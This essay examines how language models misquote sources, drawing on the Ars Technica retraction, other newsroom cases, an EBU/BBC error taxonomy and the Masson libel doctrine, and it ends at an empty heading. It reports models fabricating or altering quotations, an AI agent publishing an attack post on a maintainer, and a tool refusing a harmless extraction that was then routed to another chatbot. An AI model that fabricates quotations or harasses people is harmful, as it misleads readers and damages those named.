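# What counts as a faithful quotation when language models reproduce sources

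## Quotation marks, libel law and language models

A verbatim quotation presents words as exactly those of a speaker or text, while a paraphrase restates them in the writer's own words. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce both. They sometimes put quotation marks around words the source never used, or repeat its exact words in a way that changes their meaning. Journalists misused quotations in both ways long before chatbots existed, and American libel law has developed a test for judging such cases.

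### The Ars Technica retraction

In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica ran into the problem in a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had declined a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision. The account then published a blog post attacking him by name, and he described the episode on his own blog.

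On Friday 13 February, Ars Technica published an article about the affair by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland, which credited Shambaugh's blog with sentences he had not written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one, a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces another, a claim that AI agents "can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale".

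Edwards explained himself two days later in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces in full. He said he had been working from bed with COVID and a fever. He wanted to add material from Shambaugh's newest post to a draft, so he tried an experimental tool, built on the programming agent Claude Code, that was meant to extract verbatim passages for his outline. The tool refused because the post's description of harassment violated a content policy. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words". He did not check the sentences against the blog before they went into the draft. He added that Orland had no part in the error.

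Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scrapers, so he had guessed that a chatbot failed to open the page and made up something plausible instead. But if Edwards's account is right, the model was given the text and still got the wording wrong.

Ars Technica withdrew the article. 404 Media dates the withdrawal to later the same Friday, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates it to the Sunday, when an apology by the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, replaced the article. Fisher called the sentences "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and stated the rule they broke: "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said." Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. The site also promised readers a guide to its use of AI, and the AI Incident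 Database's *Incident 1392* (2026) lists the policy it later published.

Fisher called the sentences fabrications, while Edwards called them a paraphrase that had ended up inside quotation marks. Fisher's rule does not settle the disagreement, since a fair paraphrase also reflects what a source said. A strict standard would require the words inside the marks to match the source to the letter. The U.S. Supreme Court set a looser one in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), holding that an altered quotation is false, for the purposes of libel, only if the alteration materially changes the meaning.

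### What a reader gains from a quotation

Quotation marks give readers something closer to evidence than a paraphrase, which leaves them with only the author's word for what the source said. In *Masson* the Court observed that quotation marks add authority to the statement and credibility to the author, and let readers form their own conclusions and test the author's against them. This effect is strongest when the remark damages the speaker. People seldom speak against their own interest without reason, so readers believe a confession of arrogance or dishonesty more readily than the same charge from a critic.

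Wording also carries information that a summary loses. In April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quotation ran in print and stayed on the web until 1 May. The newspaper then admitted, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. He had not used the word in the speech quoted in the corrected article. The summary may have captured his opinion of the defectors, but "turncoat" is an insult, and readers want to know whether a party leader insults his opponents or merely disagrees with them.

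Rosenbaum (2026) describes a similar case in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. His book about AI and truth went to press with 26 quotations that failed later checking. One person had never used a phrase the book attributed to them, but told The New York Times (2026) that one might say such a thing about their work "without the quotation marks, and I think it would be OK". The only error with that phrase was putting it in quotation marks.

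### The legal terms

Libel is a false written statement that damages a person's reputation. The California statute that applied in *Masson* covers writing that exposes someone to hatred, contempt or ridicule, or that tends to injure them in their occupation.

In libel cases, courts look for substantial truth, so small inaccuracies do not make a statement false if its gist is true. But a quotation can be false either in what the quoted sentence asserts or in the claim that the person said it. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had invented the remark, the attribution could have harmed Lennon whether or not the Beatles were more popular.

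A public figure is, roughly, someone with wide fame or a prominent part in a public controversy. The First Amendment makes it harder for such a person to win a libel case. They must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Actual malice does not mean spite, and the Court conceded that the term confuses people and recommended that judges give juries the definition instead. Recklessness requires more than carelessness. The publisher must have had serious doubts about the statement, or a high degree of awareness that it was probably false.

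Summary judgment ends a case before trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. *Masson* reached the Supreme Court at that stage, so the justices asked what a jury could conclude about the disputed quotations and did not decide whether the journalist had falsified them.

Under these terms, libel law would cover little of the Ars Technica case. The invented sentences were sober remarks about technology, unlikely to bring anyone into contempt. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, he would also have to show that Edwards knew or strongly suspected that the words were wrong, and Edwards's own account describes haste and a missed check. Yet the quotations plainly failed by the standards of journalism. The useful part of libel law for judging quotations is its treatment of falsity, which compares what the source said with what the reader took it to have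 said. Its rules on blame and damage to reputation don't determine whether a quotation is faithful, and the rule on blame would be hard to apply to a language model because it depends on what a writer knew or suspected.

### How a language model produces a quotation

A language model generates text piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ that follows some earlier text c, the probability of the whole is a product:

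P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The earlier text c includes whatever the user has typed or pasted. If it contains the source, the model can copy it by giving a high probability at each step to the document's next token. Otherwise, the model can only draw on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It often reproduces a famous speech word for word, since the speech appears many times in the training text. An obscure blog post may have had little or no effect on the parameters, but the model will still produce a sentence that such a post might contain.

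An opening quotation mark is one more token in this sequence. It makes quotation-like text more probable, because such text follows quotation marks in the training data, but it does not switch the model into a copying mode. Ordinary generation also does not include a step that compares the finished passage with the source, although developers can add a separate program to do this.

Even careful copying can introduce errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a model copying from a document picks the right next token 999 times in 1,000, and that its errors are independent. A quotation of 100 tokens is then exact with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, so roughly one such quotation in ten contains an error. The error will seldom be gibberish, because the most likely alternatives to the right word are near-synonyms and smoother phrasings. After making such a substitution, the model continues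 from its own altered text.

Errors of this kind are hard to see. Rosenbaum recalls that he and his editors caught the obvious ones, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read cleanly. He also reports that AI "fixed" some of his quotations during editing. A model revising a chapter generates the words inside quotation marks by the same process as the words outside them, so a request to improve the prose can also change the quotations.

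A person can turn a model's fair summary into a misquotation by adding quotation marks. In the Poilievre case, according to the newspaper, the AI tool added the marks. Edwards's statement leaves open whether ChatGPT put its sentences in quotation marks or he did when he moved them from his notes to the draft.

### Five kinds of error

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public service media, and the BBC published the fullest classification of these errors, in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*. The toolkit accompanies a study in which 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. It divides errors in direct quotation into four kinds, shown in the first four rows below with examples from the evaluators. The fifth row, with an invented example, adds a danger that the Court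 pointed out in *Masson*, that an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | Nothing in the source corresponds to the quotation. | Perplexity, answering a question about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, gave quotations from a union and the city council that its cited sources do not contain. |
| Altered quotation | The source contains something that corresponds, but in other words. | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, as saying "stupid trade war". He had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." |
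| Wrong attribution | Somebody said the words, but the answer names or describes the wrong speaker. | ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with a remark by his minister Yulia Svyrydenko. |
| Quotation not signalled | The source's exact words appear without quotation marks. | Perplexity ran direct quotations and paraphrases together in an answer about Zelensky's clothes. |
| Exact words used misleadingly | The words and the speaker are right, but the selection or the setting changes the meaning. | A critic calls a film "brilliant for ten minutes"; a model reports that the critic found it "brilliant". |

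The quotation from the film review would pass the checklist for quotations in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which requires the exact words in the same order, the right speaker, and a clear sign that the words are verbatim. The toolkit treats missing context as a failing of answers in general. Missing context also belongs among the quotation errors, because accurate wording can make a distortion more convincing. A suspicious reader who looks up the review will find "brilliant" in it.

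When an assistant quotes a source without signalling it, readers take the words for the assistant's own and the source loses credit, which is why an evaluator from the American broadcaster NPR raised plagiarism. Readers don't get a false idea of what the source said, so a test based on changes of meaning is poorly suited to catching this problem. Wrong attribution does give readers a false idea. When a remark that only Zelensky's minister made is attributed to Zelensky, it is as good as fabricated from Zelensky's point of view.

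Altered quotations vary most in how much harm they do. Trudeau did call something stupid, and the phrase probably came from several news outlets' reports that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. The evaluator still thought the change of tone could mislead. A second example in the toolkit is worse. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity, answering a question about Türkiye, changed this to "remain unmet". That turned a refusal to negotiate into a finding about Türkiye's record. A check that compares only the words will flag both quotations but cannot rank them by harm.

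It can be hard to tell an altered quotation from a fabricated one. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, apologised in March 2026 for quotations in his newsletter that came from AI summaries of reports. A freelance journalist had found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. Vandermeersch wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the people he had misquoted, rejects this defence, arguing that there was nothing to paraphrase because the writer could find no occasion on which they had said anything similar.

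The same doubt applies to the sentences in Ars Technica. 404 Media looked for one of them in Shambaugh's blog and did not find it, so the quotation was not verbatim. Someone would have to search the post for a passage that the sentence restates to learn whether the quotation was altered, as Edwards's account implies, or fabricated, as Fisher wrote. If there is no such passage, it is a material misquotation. That term covers every fabricated quotation and any quotation that misleads the reader about the source's meaning through changed words, a cut or lost context. If there is such a passage, whether the quotation is a material misquotation depends on how far the new wording departs from what Shambaugh meant.

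## The rule the US Supreme Court chose for altered quotations

### Masson, Malcolm and the tapes

The legal test for how far a quotation may depart from the speaker's words arose from a magazine profile of Jeffrey Masson, a Sanskrit scholar who had retrained as a psychoanalyst. In 1980 he became projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives, which held Freud's letters and library. He concluded that Freud had abandoned a theory tracing some mental illness to childhood sexual abuse to advance his own career and placate his colleagues. The board dismissed Masson soon after he presented his views in a 1981 lecture. Janet Malcolm, a writer for The New Yorker, interviewed him at length and published a two-part article in December 1983, which Alfred A. Knopf published as a book the next year. Much of the profile consisted of long passages in quotation marks. A Boston Globe reviewer described the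 Masson it portrayed as a "grandiose egotist" and said the portrait came from his own words.

Masson sued Malcolm, the magazine and the book's publisher for libel. Malcolm had recorded more than 40 hours of interviews, and the tapes confirmed some of the quotations he had challenged, which then dropped out of the case. Six passages remained when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, and none appeared on the tapes as Malcolm had printed it. Masson said that she had cut a crucial part of his answer from one passage and fabricated the other five, including a description of himself as "an intellectual gigolo". Malcolm replied that some conversations were not recorded, because they were walking or travelling by car or because her recorder was broken. She said that she had typed up her handwritten notes and thrown the originals away. Masson denied that she took notes during any of their conversations.

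The trial judge granted summary judgment to the defendants, and an appeals court agreed. As a public figure, Masson had to show that Malcolm knowingly or recklessly published something false. In deciding summary judgment, the judges had to assume, except where the tapes showed otherwise, that he had not said the words and that she knew this or was reckless about it. The remaining legal question was whether knowing that a quotation departs from the speaker's words amounts to knowing that it is false.

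### Five rules for a knowing misquotation

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, took the strictest position. He argued that quotation marks mean the person spoke those words, so a reporter who knows otherwise has published a knowing falsehood, however small the difference. He relied on libel law's separate requirement of damage to reputation to rule out trivial cases.

Masson asked for a slightly less strict rule, under which journalists could correct grammar and syntax, but any other change would prove actual malice if the writer knew of it. He argued that a manufactured quotation is not the kind of mistake that robust debate makes common, and that protecting deliberate falsehoods would leave the public with less reliable information.

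Judge Alex Kozinski dissented from the appeals court's ruling in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.*, arguing that "what someone says is a fact no less than what someone does". Under the five-part test he proposed, a plaintiff would have to show that the passage purports to be verbatim, that it is inaccurate, that the inaccuracy is material, that it is defamatory, and that the writer knew the words differed from the speaker's or recklessly disregarded the possibility.

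Kozinski treated little as immaterial beyond cosmetic repairs, such as dropping an "uh" or mending a false start. In one passage that did not reach the Supreme Court, Malcolm quoted Masson as calling Freud's later theory "the product of moral cowardice". On tape, Masson had called Freud a great and remarkable thinker who "just lost his courage". Kozinski conceded that the two statements have generally the same meaning, but still considered the difference material because "moral cowardice" is arguably stronger and Malcolm's version left out the praise for Freud.

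Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, chose a more tolerant rule. Knowingly altering a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the statement's meaning.

The appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had been even more lenient. In *Masson v. the New Yorker Magazine, Inc*, Alarcon (1989) wrote for the majority that courts should not infer actual malice from an altered quotation if it is a rational interpretation of an ambiguous remark or leaves the substance of an unambiguous remark unchanged. Only a quotation that the author wholly invented would support the inference by itself.

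Alarcon drew this rule from earlier cases. The mayor of Elizabeth, New Jersey, had linked the city's litter to recent immigrants, and a Spanish-language newspaper's headline had him calling Hispanics "cerdos", or pigs. An appeals court accepted the word as a fair, if inadequate, translation of "litterbug". In another case, a memoir attributed an obscene insult about a man to Ernest Hemingway, and the publisher changed it to a statement that Hemingway did not trust him. Kozinski answered that Spanish has no exact word for "litterbug", a problem that doesn't arise when quoting an English speaker in English, and that Hemingway's publisher had made the quotation less damaging. His answer is persuasive, since neither case involved a writer who quoted an English remark in English and made it more damaging.

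The lenient rule mattered most where a speaker had been unclear. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, "would have admitted" that he was right about one of Freud's case studies. On the tape Masson says that Eissler agrees with him, but Alarcon found it hard to tell whether he meant his current view or an earlier paper that took nearly the opposite one. The majority accepted Malcolm's version because the remark was ambiguous. Kozinski would have allowed her to give the same reading in her own words. The quotation marks hid the ambiguity from readers, and Masson had no remedy if she had guessed wrong.

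An invented case shows where the rules diverge. A fire chief says on tape: "We was slow with the pumps that night, and some people will never forgive us." A reporter who has the tape could knowingly print any of these versions:

- "We were slow with the pumps that night, and some people will never forgive us."
- "We took too long with the pumps that night, and there are people who will never forgive us."
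- "We let those people down."

The last version turns the chief's remark about other people's anger into an admission of fault. That is a rational reading of his words, but he might equally have thought the anger was unfair.

| Rule | Grammar corrected | Reworded, same meaning | Ambiguity resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | False | False | False |
| Masson | Not false | False | False |
| Kozinski | Not false | Doubtful | False |
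| Supreme Court majority | Not false | Not false | False, if a jury finds the change material |
| Ninth Circuit majority | Not false | Not false | Not false |

White mentioned no exception for grammar. It is unclear how Kozinski would judge the second version, because he accepted slight alterations that kept a speaker's central meaning but objected when Malcolm completely rephrased a statement.

### How the majority reached its rule

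Kennedy conceded that any alteration of a verbatim quotation is false in some sense, but denied that this sense mattered for actual malice. His first reason was the way journalists work. An interviewer who writes from notes has to reconstruct sentences, and knows that some of the words are her own. Under Masson's rule, she would lose First Amendment protection even if she had accurately reported the substance of damaging things her subject said about himself.

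The U.S. Supreme Court thought it misleading to suggest that a quotation of speech will be completely accurate, even when the journalist has a tape recording. The journalist has to add punctuation, and print loses the speaker's emphasis on a word, which may have been essential to the meaning. People also ramble, so somebody has to make their remarks intelligible. And if a speaker says one name while obviously meaning another, a journalist can preserve the intended meaning by changing the word.

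Masson had already accepted that journalists may correct grammar, so the next question was which changes go beyond that. Kennedy could think of no way for a court or jury to draw that line except by the meaning a statement conveys to a reasonable reader. For example, a man who says "I didn't do nothing" is usually denying that he did anything, and a reporter who prints "I didn't do anything" has corrected his grammar. But if he stressed "nothing" because someone had accused him of standing idly by, the same correction reverses his meaning.

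Kennedy's remaining argument rested on the purpose of libel law, which is to compensate people for the harm false statements do to their reputations. An alteration that leaves the meaning materially the same does the speaker no such harm. The law already overlooked small inaccuracies under the doctrine of substantial truth, and he declined to create a special test for quotations. Following a legal treatise, he treated a statement as false only if it left readers with a different impression than the truth would have.

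The majority interprets meaning broadly, to include what readers learn from how somebody speaks or from the fact that they said something at all, as in the Court's example of Lennon and the Beatles. The Court held that a jury could find five of the six passages false by this standard, all except Masson's explanation of why he had changed his middle name.

### Why quotation marks leave no room for interpretation

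The idea of protecting rational interpretations came from two earlier Supreme Court cases. One was *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), which concerned a Time magazine article about a 1961 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights. The report listed allegations from a lawsuit against a group of Chicago policemen led by a senior detective named Pape. Time quoted from the summary of the complaint without telling readers that the charges were the complainant's and not the Commission's findings. According to the Court, the article's author admitted that he knew what "alleged" meant but maintained that the article was accurate given the full context of the report. The Court ruled for Time because the Commission had left it unclear whether readers should believe the allegations, and leaving out "alleged" reflected one rational interpretation of an ambiguous document.

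*Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984) arose from a loudspeaker review in the magazine Consumer Reports. The reviewer had tried to put into words how music sounded through the speakers. The Court treated his choice of language, even if it reflected a misconception, as the kind of inaccuracy that is common in open debate.

In *Masson* Kennedy distinguished both cases on the ground that a writer who uses quotation marks is telling readers that they are getting the subject's own statement rather than an interpretation of it. The distinction fits *Bose* better than *Pape*, because Time had used quotation too. But the dispute in *Pape* was over whether Time should have presented the Commission's words as findings or as allegations, and the source was unclear on that point. Nobody accused Time of inventing the words. Kozinski had drawn this distinction in the court below, where he wrote that Masson's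 meaning might have been ambiguous but there was no ambiguity about which words he had uttered.

The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned that if courts protected rational interpretations inside quotation marks, journalists could put statements in their subjects' mouths without fear of liability, and readers could not tell the subject's words from the author's. Public figures might then avoid reporters, which would hurt the press as well. White and Scalia joined this part of the opinion, so all nine justices rejected protection for rational interpretations, but only seven endorsed the material-change rule.

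The two tests are easy to confuse because both involve meaning. Under rational interpretation, a court asks whether a writer could reasonably have understood the remark in a certain way, so a remark with two reasonable readings would support two incompatible quotations. Under the material-change test, a court compares what the original conveyed with what the quotation conveys. If the original left a question open and the quotation settles it, the quotation conveys something the speaker did not say. The majority did not spell this out, but Kozinski argued in a footnote that a writer who removes an ambiguity changes the spirit of the remark.

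### White's objections

White thought the majority had recognised what quotation marks assert but ignored the consequence. He complained that under its standard "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". On the facts the Court had to assume, Malcolm wrote that Masson had said certain things when she knew he had not. White called this a knowing falsehood by any definition of the term and saw no need to inquire further into meaning.

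White did not expect every misquotation to go to trial. If Malcolm had quoted Masson as saying that he wore contact lenses, when Masson had said nothing about his eyes or vision, a judge would dismiss the case because no reasonable jury could find the remark libellous. He expected the same result if Masson had said that his mother spoiled him as a child and Malcolm had changed "my Mother" to "my parents".

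The majority's reasons did not persuade White. An author who cannot remember the exact words can report them without quotation marks, so that readers know they are relying on the author. An author who has a tape cannot blame a failing memory, and can paraphrase any recorded remark that needs reconstruction. A plaintiff who sued over a harmless misquotation would lose because it was not defamatory, which is a separate question from whether the author knew that the words were wrong. White also found the majority's test harder to manage and thought that it gave judges a decision belonging to juries. He objected that a judge would measure the change in meaning from his own point of view instead of asking whether reasonable jurors could find the misquotation libellous.

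This last objection is the weakest, because the majority did ask what a jury could find about the passages it sent back. It settled the matter itself only for the passage about Masson's middle name, the only one on which White would have reached a different result. The media lawyer James Goodale concluded that the decision was no great victory for the press, since the Court had applied its new rule in a way that required a jury trial.

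White's advice to paraphrase is much harder to answer. Kennedy feared that a strict rule would force a radical change in journalism, but Kozinski had shown that at least one leading newsroom already held itself to such a rule. In 1984 an internal bulletin at The New York Times criticised the paper for compressing a remark by the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon, even though the meaning had hardly changed. The bulletin allowed staff to tidy a speaker's prose, "but only after removing the quotation marks". The Associated Press stylebook was looser, advising reporters to correct slips of grammar that pass unnoticed in speech but embarrass people in print. Under White's rule, a reporter who followed that advice would have knowingly told a falsehood, though courts would seldom have awarded damages for it.

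His two examples are less alike than he suggested. The remark about contact lenses was fabricated, and White's rule handles it more simply than the majority's because there is no original statement whose meaning could have changed. The remark about being spoiled was altered, and the alteration changed its meaning by bringing in the father. Readers of a profile of a psychoanalyst might well care which parent he blamed. White thought the change trivial because it would not damage Masson's reputation, but a misquotation can mislead readers without damaging anyone. His rule relies on the defamation requirement to separate serious cases from trivial ones. Someone applying his rule only to judge accuracy would have no such filter, and would have to treat a corrected verb and an invented confession alike.

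### When the source is a written text

Kennedy's practical arguments concern speech, but language models quote mainly from text. An article or judgment is already punctuated, and its author has usually removed the false starts. Software can copy a passage from it exactly, character by character. A model that generates a quotation token by token may still get it wrong, but nothing about the source makes reconstruction necessary. When the source is text, there is no good answer to White's question about why a reconstruction should stand in quotation marks.

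Some of the difficulties carry over to written sources. A written source can contain an obvious mistake, such as the wrong name, but the writer can correct it openly by marking the change. A source in another language is harder to quote, because no English quotation can reproduce its words. Somebody has to choose the English ones, as the newspaper in Elizabeth had to choose a word for "litterbug".

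Kennedy's argument about drawing lines is also weaker when the source is a text that anyone can copy exactly. If journalists may make some unmarked changes, courts need a way to tell permissible changes from the rest, and Kennedy could find none apart from meaning. But there is no need to permit unmarked changes to a text that can be copied exactly, so comparing the words will identify every departure. The comparison will not show which departures mislead the reader, or detect an exact quotation taken out of context.

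His argument from the purpose of libel law applies to text as much as to speech. Changing an essayist's words without changing their meaning does not injure the essayist's reputation. A court would therefore probably judge a misquoted book by the same test as a misquoted interview. The U.S. Supreme Court's treatment of the tapes supports this, because the justices did not apply a stricter standard of falsity to taped remarks. Malcolm had the recordings and no tight deadline, so she could have checked her quotations, and the justices counted this as evidence that she had altered the words deliberately or recklessly.

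A misquotation is also harder to excuse when the text was easy to copy, but it is no more misleading. It is reasonable to require the exact words when quoting written sources, and then to use the material-change test to decide how serious a failure is.

### Two trials and an appeal

After the Supreme Court's decision, the Ninth Circuit released Knopf from the case, and Malcolm and The New Yorker went to trial in San Francisco in May 1993 over the five remaining quotations. The judge's later ruling, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (Lynch, 1993), describes how one of them came into print. Malcolm's typed draft had Masson imagining "parties and laughter and fun" at the house where Freud's daughter Anna lived. She crossed the sentence out and wrote another by hand, in which he said he would have made the house "a place of sex, women, fun". A libel lawyer suggested deleting the phrase. Gardner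 Botsford, who edited the article and was married to Malcolm, assured the lawyer that it was on tape. Malcolm then told Botsford that it was only in her notes. Botsford checked the notes, found the words and was satisfied.

The jurors also heard evidence about "compression", or joining remarks from different parts of a conversation. William Shawn, the magazine's editor-in-chief, had testified that this was acceptable if it did not distort what the person was saying. According to Lynch, the jury found all five quotations false and defamatory. It found that Malcolm had published two of them knowing they were false or recklessly disregarding whether they were: the "sex, women, fun" remark and the passage from which she had cut part of Masson's answer. The jury cleared the magazine but could not agree on damages. The jurors were reportedly divided between $1 and $1 million, according to the Christian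 Science Monitor's *Libel Verdict Sends Tremors Through US Newsrooms*. Lynch ordered a new trial of the whole case against Malcolm.

In November 1994 a second jury found in Malcolm's favour. Alarcon (1996) set out the jury's findings in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine Inc*, when Masson appealed. Masson had failed to prove that three of the quotations were false, including "intellectual gigolo" and "sex, women, fun". A fourth, in which he seemed to disown a remark from his lecture, was not defamatory. Malcolm had neither known that the passage with the cut was false nor acted recklessly.

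The evidence suggests that the two juries disagreed about what Masson had said rather than about whether a change in wording was material. The three quotations on which they disagreed about falsity were the ones that Malcolm said Masson had spoken over breakfast in New York in May 1983. Both juries found the other two quotations false. Jurors who believed Malcolm about the breakfast, or who were unsure, could find that Masson had not proved his case without considering whether the meaning had changed. A dispute about what the source said rarely arises with a published text, since anyone can look it up.

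The judge had told the second jury that Masson must prove both that he had not made the statement and that Malcolm had deliberately or recklessly altered any words he did speak so as to change their meaning materially. On appeal, Masson objected that the second requirement made no sense for a quotation that was entirely invented. Alarcon upheld the instruction in June 1996, explaining that it did not require Masson to prove an alteration of words he had never spoken. The material-change test applies only when there is an original to compare with the quotation. An entirely invented quotation is false because the person said nothing of the kind.

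The Supreme Court defined the falsity that a libel plaintiff has to prove, but none of these decisions laid down how journalists ought to quote. Goodale pointed out that under the Court's definition, a journalist can knowingly misquote someone without liability if the "gist or sting" is the same. Journalists disagreed about whether an editor should accept such a quotation. After the first trial, the Los Angeles Times' *Jury's Libel Message* quoted Tom Goldstein, dean of the journalism school at Berkeley, who knew many New Yorker writers "who wouldn't dream of" weaving separate remarks into one quotation. An editor at another leading magazine saw nothing wrong with it if the remarks concerned the same subject. Even Shawn, who defended compression in his testimony, had told a newspaper that the magazine's ideal was a verbatim quotation. The verdict that cleared Malcolm of libel did not endorse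 her methods either, since the jury had found two of her five quotations false, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jury finds New Yorker writer acted without actual malice* (1994) noted.

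## Deciding what the quotation marks promise the reader

A misquotation misleads readers only if they believe they are reading someone's actual words. So before comparing a quotation with its source, a checker must decide whether the passage is presented as verbatim and how exact a reader would expect it to be. Courts decide this by considering how a reasonable reader, an imagined ordinary reader, would understand the passage.

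### An invented conversation that fooled nobody

In December 1983, Peter Bunzel reviewed a local television documentary on sex education for the Los Angeles Herald Examiner and said it exploited its subject. His "impression", he wrote, was that the executive producer, Walt Baker, had told his writer to pour on the innuendo "and as much bare flesh as we can get away with". Bunzel put the whole instruction in quotation marks. Baker sued for libel, arguing that readers take anything inside quotation marks as an accurate report.

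Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of California in *Baker v. Los Angeles Herald Examiner*, Chief Justice Bird (1986) rejected the argument. Writers use quotation marks for many purposes, so she considered the wording, the rest of the column and its likely readers. By writing "My impression is", Bunzel warned readers that he was not vouching for what followed. The instruction was too lurid to pass for a real one, the column was sarcastic throughout, and people read reviews to learn what the critic thinks. Bird conceded that the quotation might have implied that Bunzel had talked to the writer, but she did not think readers of a television review would expect him to have done so.

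In a footnote she rewrote the sentence without the inner quotation marks, so that Baker "probably told" his writer that innuendo and nudity would bring higher ratings. She remarked only that this version was less entertaining. The rewritten sentence makes much the same accusation as the original, which suggests that Bunzel's quotation marks added colour but no evidence.

Baker had relied on a case about the actor Tom Selleck. A magazine ran remarks about Selleck's love life under the headline "Tom Selleck's love secrets -- By His Father", with a photograph of the father and the caption "His Father Reveals All". The father denied making the remarks and sued. The article gave no sign that the remarks might be invented, and readers would naturally have assumed that he had given an interview.

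Bird was deciding whether Bunzel had stated a fact or an opinion, and the U.S. Supreme Court has since refused to exempt everything labelled opinion from libel law. But the Court adopted her point about punctuation in *Masson*. It added that readers might not take quotations literally in a docudrama, historical fiction, or a work whose author admits to recreating conversations from memory.

Janet Malcolm's profile of Jeffrey Masson contained no such clue. It was nonfiction based on many interviews, quoted him at length, and appeared in a magazine known for scrupulous accuracy. The Court concluded that a jury could find that readers would take the quotations as "nearly verbatim" reports. Malcolm could still try to persuade the jury otherwise, but she had already described her own standard in print. Replying to a letter from Masson in The New York Times Book Review, she wrote that he had said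 everything she quoted "almost word for word", and that "almost" covered only corrections of syntax.

Quotation marks can mean different things within a single passage. Malcolm has Masson predict that other analysts will beg him to take back what he has said about their profession, and she gives their plea as a quotation inside his. The outer marks present all of this as Masson's words, but the inner ones don't indicate that the analysts said anything, because he is imagining the scene. In another passage, he reports what two senior colleagues told him "in their way, if not in so many words", so his report shouldn't be taken as their exact wording. A program that treats every pair of quotation marks alike would search for a source for the analysts' plea and report it as fabricated.

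### Quotation marks in a model's answer

A chatbot's answer to a factual question usually resembles Malcolm's profile more than Bunzel's column. Its tone is sober, it often links to sources, and nothing suggests that the quotations are a literary device. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* requires exact words in partial quotations as well as full ones.

Layout can strengthen the claim that someone said the quoted words. One of the quotations Perplexity fabricated about the Birmingham refuse strike appeared under the heading "Key quotes". Readers who see that heading expect a selection of things somebody really said and have no reason to suspect a summary.

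Block quotations are less clear. In a printed book, an indented passage needs no quotation marks because the indentation shows that it is a quotation. Chatbots also indent notes, sample emails and summaries, so readers have to rely on the words around the block. A block is presented as verbatim if a speaker's name follows it or the sentence before it ends with "the judge wrote:", but not if it is introduced as a summary.

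Writers put scare quotes around a word to distance themselves from it. If a model writes that a committee's "review" lasted ten minutes, the quotation marks cast doubt on whether it was really a review, and there may be no speaker to check. But if the committee had announced a review, readers could reasonably think the model was repeating the committee's word. The ambiguity disappears once the sentence attributes the phrase to someone. Gemini told a user, in German, that Hungary's Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, with the description in quotation marks. The answer named no speaker but cited a source, and evaluators from the German broadcaster ZDF did not find the phrase there. They were right to treat it as a fabricated quotation, because "is described as" means that somebody used those words.

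Readers usually know when a quotation is translated, as when a German chancellor's speech to the Bundestag is quoted in English. They can expect the translation to be accurate, and where the original language isn't obvious, the writer should say that the words are translated. A model may also encounter an English speaker's remark in a foreign-language newspaper. Translating it back into English will probably produce different words, and the reader, who knows that the speaker used English, will take them as the original. Such a back-translation is an altered quotation, so the model should paraphrase the remark unless it can find the English text.

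Quotations from memory raise a similar problem. A memoirist who warns that the dialogue is reconstructed has told readers that it may not be verbatim. A model could likewise write that a passage is "roughly" what an author wrote, or that it is quoting without access to the text. Such a warning is acceptable if it appears next to the quotation and refers to its wording, but the model would do better to drop the quotation marks, since a reader who copies the sentence may leave out the warning.

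Users can also ask a model to invent quotations. Someone who requests a dialogue between Darwin and Aristotle knows that neither man spoke the lines, just as Bunzel's readers knew that he was imagining the producer's instructions. If the user then posted one of the lines online under Darwin's name, the user would be presenting it as something Darwin really said, and the post rather than the model's answer would mislead readers.

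### Whether a general warning changes what people believe

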